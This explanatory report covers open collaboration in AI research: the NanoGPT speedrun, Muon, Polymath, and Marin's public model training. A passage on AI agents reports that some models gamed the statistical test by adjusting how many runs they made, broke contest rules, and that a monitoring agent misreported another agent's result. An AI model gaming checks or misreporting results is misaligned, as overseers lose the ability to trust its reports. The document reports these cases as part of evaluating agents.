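Finally, a finished model combines computing, data and algorithms from many people, and it's hard to say how much each person contributed. An interviewee from an academic laboratory said this made it nearly impossible to agree on ownership or a division of profits. Software has a similar problem, since the number of lines someone writes is a poor measure of the value of their work, but volunteers contribute anyway. The difficulty of assigning credit probably deters companies more than individuals.

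Developers could remove some of these obstacles. Fully open models such as Olmo 3 already come with their training data. If secrecy were the main obstacle, fully open models should attract many more outside contributions than other open models, but Ye and Zhou didn't compare the two groups.

### Where open model projects do collaborate

Interviews with people who build open models suggest that publishing everything would not be enough to make training a model collaborative. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 developers from 14 projects, ranging from Meta's Llama to volunteer groups. It found plenty of collaboration on data, software, tests, documentation and access to computing, but a small team usually trained the model itself.

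The SpeakLeash Foundation, a Polish non-profit that develops the Bielik models, divides its work this way. Its online community has about 100 active members, who built tools for collecting data. The community also gave more than 60,000 responses to surveys about toxic text. The foundation's internal team did most of the training. One of its developers said involving 300 people in that stage would be inefficient, and doubted that Poland had many more experts at the required level.

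Data work is easier to share because a native speaker can write or judge a sentence without knowing how to train a model. The Aya project, led by the non-profit arm of the AI company Cohere, drew more than 3,000 contributors and aimed to cover 101 languages. People can also use a dataset without coordinating with its makers. Outside developers used the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's Infinity Instruct dataset in post-training more than 130 models within three months of its release.

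Outsiders are also well placed to write tests, because no laboratory can write good ones for every language and subject, and adding a test doesn't require changing the model. Linåker and colleagues found that developers relied heavily on shared tests even during post-training, when they did little else in the open.

GPT-NeoX, a model-training library from the non-profit group EleutherAI, is ordinary code that outsiders can read and edit. Even so, an EleutherAI developer said that outside contributions were rare because few people had the expertise. The difficulty of editing weights can't explain this. The developer's account supports the earlier argument that specialised work may have too few qualified contributors, however open the project is.

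The BigScience Workshop went further than most in opening the early stages. More than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 organisations worked on its BLOOM model, which they trained on a French public supercomputer. Separate groups handled areas such as data and model design. But Hugging Face coordinated the project, with 12 to 45 people working on it full-time. Only Hugging Face staff dealt with the computing centre's administrators, and the company's chief scientific officer had the final say. The EleutherAI developer thought that running research by committee had slowed the project a great deal.

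Linåker and colleagues use Raymond's terms to describe the usual pattern, in which a small group develops a model privately, as in a "cathedral", and outsiders contribute after its release, as in a "bazaar". Marin is an exception because it works in public from the start. Even after release, model projects only partly resemble a bazaar, because most people who adapt a model create a separate version, whereas Linux users send fixes back to a shared program.

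These interviews come mainly from successful, well-known projects, so they are better evidence of where collaboration can work than of how often it does. Developers may also remember their collaborations as more open than they were. One of the four researchers works for Hugging Face, which also employed some of the interviewees.

### Adapters and merged models

Some techniques let people add to a model without editing all its weights. One of the most common is the low-rank adapter, a small module that someone trains on top of a finished model. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. If W is one of these, the adapted model replaces it with

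W′ = W + BA.

W has d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so multiplying B by A gives a grid of the same shape as W. Training changes only A and B. The adapter is small because r, called the rank, is small.

Ordinary fine-tuning of W would adjust d × k weights, whereas the adapter has r × (d + k). If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, 256 times fewer than the roughly 16.8 million in W. Suppose a model with 7 billion weights has 32 layers, and a contributor adds adapters to four such matrices in each layer. The adapters would contain about 8.4 million weights, or 0.12% of the model's total. At two bytes per weight, they would take up about 17 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model.

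In exchange for the saving, the adapter can't make every change that full fine-tuning could, because every column of BA is a mixture of the same r columns of B. It may be enough to teach a model a style or a narrow task, but not a large body of new knowledge.

Adapters restore some of the modularity that weights lack. One person can train an adapter for legal documents while another trains one for medical notes, and neither has to change the original model. Users can test the model with and without an adapter and discard the adapter if it doesn't help. Contributors still need enough hardware to run the original model during training, so not everyone can train adapters for the largest models.

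Model merging goes a step further by combining the weights of several models. In a simple version, the models are fine-tuned copies of the same original, and a developer adds a share of each copy's changes back to it. Suppose a particular weight is 0.50 in the original, 0.58 in a legal version and 0.46 in a medical version. Adding half of each change gives

0.50 + ½(0.08) + ½(−0.04) = 0.52.

The developer repeats this for every weight, with no further training. But no one can tell from the arithmetic whether 0.52 preserves the legal skill, the medical skill or neither. When two programmers change the same line of code, their tools flag the conflict and someone can read both versions. With merged weights, the only practical way to find a conflict is to test the merged model.

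Combining adapters has the same problem. Two adapters may each work well alone, but when they are combined, later layers receive inputs that both have altered, and neither contributor trained for that. Ten adapters make 45 possible pairs to test, not counting larger combinations. Ye and Zhou call this "pseudo-modularity", and one of their interviewees described adapters and merging as attempts to emulate real modularity.

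Both techniques also depend on a model that someone else has trained. Contributors can specialise it, but they can't change the data and design choices made in pretraining. When the developer trains a replacement, old adapters may not fit it, and their makers usually have to retrain them. In open software, a merged fix normally carries over into the next release.

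## Open research when results are cheap to check

People can improve a model together by sharing the program that trains it and retraining from scratch after each change, rather than editing the model's weights. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model quickly, work this way. Each record-breaking program becomes the starting point for the next entrant.

The contest meets most of the conditions that Raymond and Benkler described for open software. Entrants started with a working program, and they can change one part at a time and test each change for a few dollars. In two years they cut the training time from 45 minutes to about 81 seconds. The contest also produced Muon, a training method that two Chinese companies later used in models thousands of times larger.

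### How someone sets a record

The machine-learning researcher Keller Jordan runs the contest. The task in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) is to train a language model to a validation loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Jordan took the target from a program by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that reproduced GPT-2, a small 2019 model with 124 million weights. Karpathy's program took 45 minutes, which became the first record in May 2024.

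Validation loss measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For a text of N tokens, it is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3.28, or about 3.8%. Every entrant's model faces the same 10.5 million tokens of validation text.

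Entrants may change the architecture, the training method and the low-level code, but not the text used to train the model or measure its loss. They submit the new program with logs of their training runs. Because results vary from run to run, the logs must show, at the 1% significance level, that the program's average loss meets the target of 3.28. This means that if the true average were exactly 3.28, results that good would occur less than 1% of the time.

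A small improvement can take a lot of work. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes a May 2026 entry for which three Yale students tried about two dozen changes, each in its own copy of the program. They rejected about a third after one training run each. They tested most of the others in eight runs each, and most of those changes failed too. Several new training methods needed more steps to warm up than the contest's short runs allow. Other changes made each step faster but forced the computer to recompile the program, which took more time than they saved.

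The change that worked involved attention, the operation with which a language model combines information from different positions in a text. At each position, the output of attention includes some information about the token at that position, which the model already has. The students used a published formula to remove it, and added an adjustable strength:

y ← y − tanh(α) ⟨y, v̂⟩ v̂.

Here y is the output of attention, v̂ is the direction that represents the token's own contribution, and ⟨y, v̂⟩ is how much of y points in that direction. α sets how much of that component to remove. The students first removed all of it in three layers and narrowly missed the target. They then made α a learned value, separate for each of 36 parts of the model, which left enough margin to shorten training by 30 steps. The table gives averages over ten runs on eight H200 chips, which are similar to the H100.

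| Program | Training steps | Time (seconds) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing record | 1,440 | 80.40 | 3.27941 |
| Existing record, shortened | 1,410 | 78.76 | 3.28316 |
| Shortened, with the new formula | 1,410 | 79.85 | 3.27865 |

Shortening the training without the formula missed the target, so the students had good reason to credit the formula with the gain. Their ten losses had a standard deviation of 0.00105, which gives a test statistic of

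t = (3.28 − 3.27865) / (0.00105 / √10) ≈ 4.1.

With ten runs, an entry needs a t of about 2.8 to pass.

At $2 per chip-hour, the price used earlier for Olmo 3, ten such runs cost less than $4. Ten runs of Karpathy's original program would have cost about $120, so each record has also made the next idea cheaper to test.

Entries need to be timed on a common machine, because the same program can run at different speeds on the same type of chip. A recent record took 85.9 seconds on a machine the students rented, but roughly 81.8 seconds on the contest's official hardware, where Jordan validates entries. The students put their new official time at 81.2 seconds, 33 times faster than Karpathy's program.

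### Where the improvements came from

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and made training 31 times faster. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, classified each record by the origin of its main idea. Speedups multiply, so doubling a program's speed and then tripling it makes the program six times as fast. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, substantially adapted ideas by a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest by a factor of 1.6.

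Many of the most valuable changes were simple. In November 2024 one contributor switched to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for computing attention efficiently, and cut the record from 7.2 minutes to 5.0. Changes that METR rated shallow or moderate produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, made with the help of an AI model, but anyone can use the public logs and code to dispute them.

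Speedrun entrants have therefore done more to find, test and combine ideas than to originate them. This is still useful research, because papers propose far more training methods than any laboratory can try, and often test them against a poorly tuned alternative. A speedrun entrant has to beat a program that dozens of people have spent months tuning. Jordan gave "I only trust speedruns" as part of the reason for not writing a conventional paper about Muon.

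Inventions became more common as fewer easy imports remained. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The gains also came from more than software engineering. The analysis *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* found that nearly all of the improvement came from needing less computation to reach the target, and very little from doing the same computation faster.

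For this task, at least, qualified contributors were less scarce than the earlier argument about specialised research might suggest. Larry Dial, who set several records in 2025, did not work in AI and had been studying language models in spare time for about six months. A maintainer reviewing a proposal for a new architecture might have ignored someone with that background, but in the speedrun Dial could send a working program and its logs.

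### Muon

The first invention was Muon, an optimiser that Jordan and the researcher Jeremy Bernstein introduced in October 2024. An optimiser is the rule for changing a model's weights at each training step. Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

Every step produces a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. A simple optimiser moves the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. For a grid of weights W with gradient G, Muon does this in three operations:

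M ← μM + G

O = orthogonalise(M)

W ← W − ηO

M is the momentum, a running total of gradients in which older ones count for less because μ is below 1. Momentum smooths out the noise in individual gradients. The learning rate η sets how far the weights move.

Muon's distinctive step is orthogonalising M. A few strong directions usually dominate M, so if Muon used it directly, the weights would move mostly along those directions and hardly at all along the rest. Orthogonalising M keeps the directions but makes their strengths equal. If M = USVᵀ, where S holds the strengths (called singular values), the result is UVᵀ.

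Computing U and V exactly at every step would be too slow. Muon approximates the answer with Newton–Schulz steps, which require only matrix multiplication, an operation that AI chips do very quickly. It divides M by its overall size to get X, then five times replaces X with

aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X,

where a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Each replacement turns a strength s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. A strength of 0.01 ends at 0.70. One direction starts ten times weaker than the other, but the two finish with almost equal influence on the weights.

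The strengths never settle at exactly 1. Jordan found this hardly mattered, and chose values of a, b and c that raise small strengths quickly. Muon needed about a third less training data than Adam, the usual optimizer, and added less than 2% to the running time.

The idea for Muon came from a few people in direct contact, so it is not a clear example of strangers inventing something together. Bernstein had sent Jordan a draft paper, written with Laker Newhouse, that suggested using Newton–Schulz steps for a related purpose. Jordan worked out many of the details in an earlier speedrun on small images. This origin fits Lin, Frey and Wu's evidence about who conceives research. The contest then gave others a reason to believe in Muon.

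Other people also improved Muon. Varun Srivastava, who writes as varunneal and has set several records, describes a series of refinements. One replaces the fixed a, b and c with different values at each Newton–Schulz step. Another, called NorMuon, adjusts the update for how noisy its different parts are. Zichong Li, one of NorMuon's inventors, added it to the speedrun. Contributors also divided Muon's calculations among the eight chips, which had all been repeating the same ones.

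The Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large open-weight models. Moonshot first had to fix a problem that the speedrun had not exposed. During longer training, some weights grew too large. The company added weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step:

W ← W − η(O + λW),

where λ sets the amount of shrinkage. Moonshot found that Muon with weight decay outperformed both the original version and AdamW, a standard form of Adam. In the speedrun, ordinary weight decay did more harm than good, because its benefits appear over a longer run. Entrants who cared only about the record would have rejected a change that Moonshot needed. A selective form of weight decay did later help to set a speedrun record.

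Apart from the record times, Muon's history supports open research because Moonshot took the method from a public contest, found a weakness at a scale no hobbyist could afford, and published the fix. But Moonshot did that work inside the company, so the example is stronger evidence for sharing results than for developing a large model in public.

### AI agents join the contest

An automatic test that needs few resources also lets AI agents do the experiments. Karpathy's autoresearch, a small open-source program released in 2026, gives an agent one chip and a working training program. In the cycle freeCodeCamp describes, the agent edits the code, trains a model, reads the loss, decides whether to keep the change, and starts again. In one series of 276 experiments, the agent kept 29 changes, or about 10%. For the share of good ideas in the checking-cost formula, 10% is high for research, although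 noise may have made some of the 29 look better than they were. A shared version, autoresearch@home, lets agents on different people's machines pool their results and build on one another's best programs.

Agents have also set official speedrun records. METR counted four by April 2026, each credited jointly to a human and a specialised system from a different company. METR rated none of the ideas as deep, but most recent human records weren't deep either, and four cases are too few to compare the two groups. One system, Station, found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Raymond's argument about many eyeballs may therefore apply to software agents too.

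The AI company Prime Intellect ran a much larger test on a track of the speedrun that allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. Entrants compete to reach a loss of 3.28 in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using roughly 14,000 hours of H200 chip time. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, both beating the human record of 2,990.

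The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods but much worse at producing new ones. In one session Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The record-setting session built on a recent human submission, including a method called Contra-Muon. Claude Code had stopped working and found that method in the public list of submissions only after people restarted it. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also when the agents broke the contest's rules or spent too long on one approach.

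In August the company tested 18 models without internet access, so that the agents could not read recent submissions. Each run used eight H200 chips and lasted up to eight or nine days. The table below gives some of the results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The last column shows the share of the gap each model closed between the starting program (3,290 steps) and the best human claim (2,600 steps).

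| Model | Fewest steps | Days | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

The runs in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* had different lengths, but the two leading Claude models stayed ahead when compared at equal time, number of experiments or output. Small differences between models mean little, because two runs of the same model were about 54 steps apart after a day. The human claim of 2,600 steps was still awaiting approval.

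The results for GPT-5.5 give a rough idea of how much agents gain from open research. In May, Codex used this model with access to other people's submissions and reached 2,950 steps. In August, without access, the model reached only 3,234. Access explains only part of the difference, because the May sessions were also much longer and used a different test of success. But Codex had reached only 3,296 in its first May session, before it had seen Claude Code's notes, which also suggests that access helped.

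### More ideas, and more to review

In August almost every model found the same winning ideas, and none produced a fundamentally new method. The better models stood out because they ran more careful experiments. They reran experiments with borderline results, retried rejected ideas after changing the program, and removed parts that no longer helped. Weaker models often abandoned a whole family of ideas after one unlucky run or a bug they had introduced themselves.

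Agents can therefore increase the number of proposals much faster than the number of different ideas. If ten people send agents to work on the same program, a maintainer may receive the same improvement ten times. The nine duplicates add no value, but the maintainer still has to check them. Shared logs help, especially if they include failures, because an agent can look up what others have tried.

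More proposals also make lucky results more common. Suppose agents test 1,000 programs whose true average loss is exactly 3.28. A test with a 1% error rate will pass about ten of them. On average, about 0.1 of those ten should pass a second test with new random numbers, so an independent rerun removes most of the false records. The maintainer has to pay for the rerun or find someone who will.

Agents can make the problem worse by exploiting the test. Prime Intellect found in earlier runs that some models adjusted the number of training runs to pass. If an agent keeps adding runs and stops as soon as the average looks good, its real error rate is higher than 1%. For the August test, the company therefore fixed the number of runs at eight and chose the random starting points itself. A program that the agents could not edit accepted a result only if the average loss was below 3.27859, which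 would happen by chance about once in a thousand attempts. An AI monitor found no cheating in hundreds of hourly reports.

These measures move most of the checking from the maintainer to the person who runs the agent. Someone still has to read the code, because a program can meet the target in a way that nobody thought to forbid, and agents' own summaries may be unreliable. In May, a Claude monitoring agent reported Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when a run at 2,949 had apparently already passed.

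*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) used the public record to turn 19 speedrun improvements into tasks that test whether an agent can reproduce known research. The agent starts from the previous record's program and sometimes gets hints. The benchmark was possible because contributors had left a working program at every stage, which published research often lacks.

### Proofs that strangers can contribute

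Mathematicians have tried open research both with and without automatic checking of results. In January 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed on his blog that a large group try to solve a research problem in public, posting each idea as it came. This led to the first Polymath project, in which 27 people looked for a new proof of a case of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns patterns that must appear in any large enough share of the points in a high-dimensional grid. Over 37 days, they posted about 800 substantive comments and found a proof.

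Polymath is better evidence than the speedrun that strangers can help with a half-formed idea, because its participants had neither a working program nor a score. But they needed enough training to follow the argument, and other mathematicians had to read the proof to check it. Several later projects stalled. One of the most successful Polymath projects did have a score. In 2013 Yitang Zhang had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 70 million, and Polymath8 set out to lower that number. Its members reached 4,680. James Maynard, working separately, then found a more powerful method, which they used to reach 246. As with Muon, a large public group quickly improved an idea that had come from one or two people.

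Terence Tao, who took part in Polymath, used a stricter form of checking in the Equational Theories Project, which began in September 2024. The project was about magmas, which are sets with a single operation that combines any two members to give a member of the set. A magma may obey laws such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, which means that order doesn't matter. Tao asked which of the 4,694 simplest laws imply which others. This gave 4,694 × 4,693 questions, or about 22 million.

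A contributor can show that one law implies another by deriving the second from the first, or that it doesn't by finding a magma that obeys the first and breaks the second. For example, let x ◇ y be the average of x and y. Order doesn't matter, but grouping does, because (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 is 2, while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) is 1. The law about order therefore doesn't imply the law about grouping.

Contributors wrote their answers in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so nobody had to trust the contributor or even understand the argument. Amateurs, professional mathematicians and automatic theorem provers could contribute on the same terms. Computer searches quickly settled the great majority of the questions, while the hardest took months and required new ways to construct magmas. By April 2025 the project had a checked answer to every question.

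A Lean check is more reliable than a training run, because a faulty proof doesn't pass by luck. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they intended. The project was also unusually easy to divide, since contributors could work on millions of questions separately and the answers fitted together automatically. Most mathematical research isn't so easily divided, and Tao's choice of problem did much to make the collaboration possible.

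### What a shared score can miss

Every speedrun record is measured on the same validation text, so entrants could gradually select changes that suit that text and do little elsewhere. Some results suggest that this has not been a major problem. In October 2024 Jordan scaled the speedrun program up to 1.5 billion weights. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. Karpathy later used many speedrun ideas in nanochat, his project for training small chatbots. In January 2026, according to a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, he beat GPT-2's original score across 22 tests for about $73. OpenAI's training run in 2019 had cost about $43,000.

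These models were tiny by current standards. Jordan accepts that some speedrun techniques probably won't work in larger models, especially those that impose extra structure on a model. Developers can train models of several sizes and predict from the trend whether a gain will hold at larger scale, but checking each idea this way takes more compute.

As the record falls, the remaining gains also become harder to separate from noise. The students' final entry saved less than 1% of the training time. With eight runs per idea, they could not reliably detect a change in loss smaller than about 0.0014. Entrants may therefore discard many small improvements that would be valuable together. Claude Fable 5 made late progress by testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of changes.

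The contest also depends on a maintainer to run it and decide what counts. Early in 2025 Jordan banned a compiler setting that saved about three seconds of training but added about 25 minutes of preparation, which the clock did not include. After this and another change to the timing, the existing record rose from 2.93 minutes to 3.00. Jordan also excluded a 2.77-minute run because it divided text into tokens differently, but he found it interesting enough to list separately. For part of 2025 he was inactive and nobody else merged submissions, so entrants had to look for the newest program among the unmerged ones.

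Some questions, such as whether an unfinished theory of learning is worth pursuing, have no score. Even when a score exists, a new idea may be scored too early. The students found that a replacement for an existing part had to compete with something other people had tuned for months, whereas an addition only had to be better than leaving it out. Prime Intellect saw agents reject a new optimiser after trying it without first adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate. The contest records such an idea as a failure even if it only needed more work.

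## Training a large model in public

A bad idea costs a speedrun entrant a few dollars, but it can use up most of the budget of a team training a large model, because the team may have its chips for only a few months, long enough for one full run. David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford in 2024, and the project has since trained several large models in public under these conditions.

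### How Marin runs an experiment

An experiment in Marin starts as a GitHub issue, a public thread in which somebody states a hypothesis and proposes a way to test it. That person then submits a program that specifies the settings, such as the data, the model's size and the learning rate. Anyone can criticise the program before it runs. If the maintainers accept it, they run it, and the training curves appear live on a public web page. The issue ends with a conclusion, whether or not the idea worked. Marin invites outsiders to propose architectures, datasets and tests, and has its own version of the speedrun for people who want to start small.

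Many of the conclusions in Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* are only a line long. In one experiment, the team tested whether to use z-loss by default, a small penalty that keeps a model's raw scores for possible next tokens from growing too large. The team concluded that it seemed harmless and adopted it. Another experiment, on a model with 8 billion weights, found that z-loss could stop those scores from exploding near the end of training. In 2026 the team tested its recipe for a much larger model without z-loss and the loss rose sharply, as Dial recounts in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026). A technical report would usually give only the final setting, but Marin's readers can also find out why the team chose it.

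### The 32B model's loss spikes

Marin had a much harder time training its 32B model in 2025. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes a team that had shrunk over the summer to one full-time research engineer, with a few doctoral students advising when they had time. Google supplied the chips. The team posted the plan as issue 1295 and put that number in the program's name so readers could match them. The plan was mostly to scale up the recipe that had worked for the 8B model, including an architecture in the style of Meta's Llama 3.

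Training went as expected for about 70,000 steps, apart from frequent loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the loss. A model often recovers from a spike within a few steps. According to Marin's retrospective, some people watching the public curves said the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. At step 80,000 the spikes became unavoidable. The table lists what the team tried before and after that point.

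| Attempted repair | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter gradient limit | Shrinks any gradient larger than 0.2 (the old limit was 1.0) | Spikes continued |
| Limit on updates | Shrinks unusually large changes to the weights | Spikes continued, perhaps less severely |
| Skipping bad steps | Discards unusually large changes altogether | Spikes continued |
| Rebuilding the optimiser's memory | Restarts from step 80,000 with a restored history of recent updates | Stable for a few thousand steps, then spikes again |
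| Switching to Muon | Changes the rule for updating the weights | Loss eventually began to rise |
| Adding QK-Norm | Changes how attention compares tokens | Spikes disappeared |

QK-Norm worked because the fault was in the model's attention. To decide how much one position in a text should draw on another, attention compares two lists of numbers, a query q and a key k:

score = (q · k) / √d,

where d is the length of each list. Nothing in this formula limits the size of the numbers. If those in q and k all grow tenfold, the score grows a hundredfold. The model may then put nearly all its attention on one position, and a small change in the weights can suddenly move it to another. QK-Norm rescales q and k to a standard size before the comparison, so the score depends mainly on how well they match.

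The team kept the weights from step 80,000 and put them into an architecture with QK-Norm. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 6.4 trillion in the finished run.

Outsiders gave a lot of advice during the crisis. Marin thanks six people by name, among them Luca Soldaini, who worked on the rival Olmo models and suggested skipping bad steps. But published research helped more than live discussion in this case. The best evidence for adding QK-Norm, the repair that worked, came from earlier reports by the Olmo team, Google DeepMind and others. Marin's team had considered QK-Norm before the launch but left it out because the 8B model and a 70B trial had both been stable without it. In the retrospective, the team blames "hubris". The settings were public before the run, but that did not prevent the mistake.

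Two more faults appeared in the cooldown, the last stage of pretraining, in which the team lowers the learning rate and uses better data. One was in the shuffling of that data. The program chose the item to read at position x with

p(x) = (ax + b) mod N,

where N is the number of items. This reads every item once if a and N have no common factor, but the order may be far from random. If N is 1,000,000, a is 3 and b is 0, the program reads items 0, 3, 6 and so on, which may all come from the same source. Near step 190,000 the training loss shifted and never returned, while the loss on other text stayed steady. This suggested that the data had changed and the model was healthy.

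The other fault was that questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, had got into the training data through an old cached file. The questions were in a different format from the test's usual one, which seemed to lower the model's score in the usual format to about 22 points below that of the weakest comparable model. The team fixed both problems and repeated the cooldown. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%, and the average over 19 tests from 63.0 to 65.2. The abandoned cooldown had used 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth as many as the finished run.

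Marin's final average was above that of Olmo 2 32B (63.2), level with Google's Gemma 3 27B (65.1), and below Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B (68.1). Marin chose and ran the tests itself. The result was still strong for such a small team, and other developers may find the failures as useful as the model.

### How small runs predict a large one

After the 32B model, Marin tried to find such problems before the main run. Its method relies on scaling laws, which are formulas for how the loss falls as training grows. A common form is

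L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A team trains many small models, finds the values of E, A, B, α and β that best fit their losses, and then predicts the loss of the model it wants to build by entering that model's N and D.

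If the recipe fixes how N and D grow together, the team can use a simpler formula based on C, the total number of arithmetic operations:

L(C) = E + kC^−γ.

Suppose three small runs use 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations and reach losses of 3.30, 2.90 and 2.60. These losses fit a floor E of 1.70, because they exceed it by 1.60, 1.20 and 0.90, each three quarters of the one before. After three more tenfold increases in operations, the excess would be 0.38, so the predicted loss at 10²³ operations is 2.08.

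Small errors grow when a team extrapolates this far. If noise had lowered the loss of the first small run by 0.01, to 3.29, the best-fitting floor would be 1.60 and the prediction would be about 2.055, a shift of more than 0.02. Teams fit the curve to many runs to reduce this sensitivity.

The choice of small runs matters too. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, point out that many teams train all their small models with the same number of tokens per weight, so the second and third terms of the longer formula shrink together. If α and β are nearly equal, as they often are, the fit can't separate the effects of a larger model and more data. The formula may then predict well at that ratio but badly at another.

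Marin published forecasts before two runs of about 10²³ operations. For the largest model in Marin's Delphi series, with 25 billion weights, *About Delphi* reports an error of less than 0.2%. The forecast used 300 times less computing than the run. For a larger model, with 129 billion weights, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a forecast loss of 2.252. According to the summary published with Liang's post, the run's loss was lower than this. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that it was within 1% of the forecast, so the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.252.

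An error of 1% is larger than it sounds, because on the invented curve above, a run that wasted about a third of its computing would end only 1% above its forecast. An error of 0.2% would correspond to wasting about 8%. The Delphi forecast was therefore impressive, while the 129B result is better evidence that nothing went badly wrong than that the team could predict precisely. Publishing both forecasts early was valuable because nobody could adjust them afterwards or quietly drop them after a miss.

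A model's abilities are harder to forecast than its loss. Marin's models trained with less than about 10²¹ operations score close to guessing on some tests, though the probabilities they assign to the right answers rise steadily with more training compute. The team therefore predicts those probabilities first, then uses results from other models to convert them into test scores.

### The 535B run

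In August 2026, Marin began training a model with 535 billion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means most of its weights are in separate groups called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. In each layer, every token uses two shared experts and eight of 384 others. About 23 billion weights are active for each token.

Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology news site, gave the plan as 18.75 trillion tokens and about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A rule of thumb can check this. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per active weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The total is

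6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18.75 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴.

The rule leaves out some of the computation in attention, which may explain the 4% difference. The run used about 26 times as much compute as either of the two runs Marin had forecast.

Pretraining finished on 5 November, about eleven weeks after it began and nearly four weeks before the planned date. Dial gives the final length as 18 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The next stage is post-training.

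Much of the work came before the launch. Marin trained four smaller models, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion weights, to forecast the loss and look for faults. These took about 1% of the computing planned for the main run. Dial worried most about problems that nobody had thought to look for, and spent the month before the launch running the hardware hard and reading plots by eye. One fault appeared in about one run in ten, and in those runs it occurred roughly once every 10,000 steps. A calculation split across several chips gave a wrong answer, and an important set of weights collapsed.

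Another fault involved the learning rate for the embedding, the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers. At the chosen rate, the largest jump in the embedding's gradient was about six times the typical size, which seemed fine. At 1.2 times that rate, the largest jump was 60 times the typical size, and at 1.4 times the rate, it was 700 times. The recipe had looked stable but was close to failing, so the team changed how it trained the embedding.

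Marin also forecast the model's result on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many sources. The forecast was based on runs 300 times smaller, and Open Athena described it as a lower bound on performance because the team would keep improving the model during training. The team later changed the data mix and the way the chips exchanged information, which makes the forecast a weaker test of the scaling law. A better result than predicted may be due to these changes, so only a worse result would clearly count against the law.

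### BLOOM and Olmo

BigScience, the volunteer project that trained BLOOM in 2022, showed a large run in progress before Marin did, publishing its training logs as it went. The table compares both projects with Olmo 3, whose developers published their full records with the finished models.

| | BLOOM (2022) | Olmo 3 (2025) | Marin 535B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Working groups, with the final say at Hugging Face | The Allen Institute for AI and its university partners | Staff at Open Athena |
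| Who provided the computing | French public research bodies | The institute | The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation |
| Who did most of the work | 12 to 45 full-time people, among over 1,000 volunteers | The institute's research team | Ten full-time staff |
| When outsiders could take part | Before and during training | Mostly after release | Before and during training |

BLOOM had 176 billion weights, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, and was trained using a French computing grant worth an estimated €3 million. It generally did worse on English tests than GPT-3, which was two years older. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because BLOOM's volunteers had built a dataset in 46 languages and English was only part of the aim. BLOOM trained on about 366 billion tokens, or two per weight. In March 2022, the month its training began, DeepMind published evidence that training on about 20 tokens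 per weight makes the best use of computing. By then the volunteers had spent months designing BLOOM in the open, and the supercomputer time was already booked.

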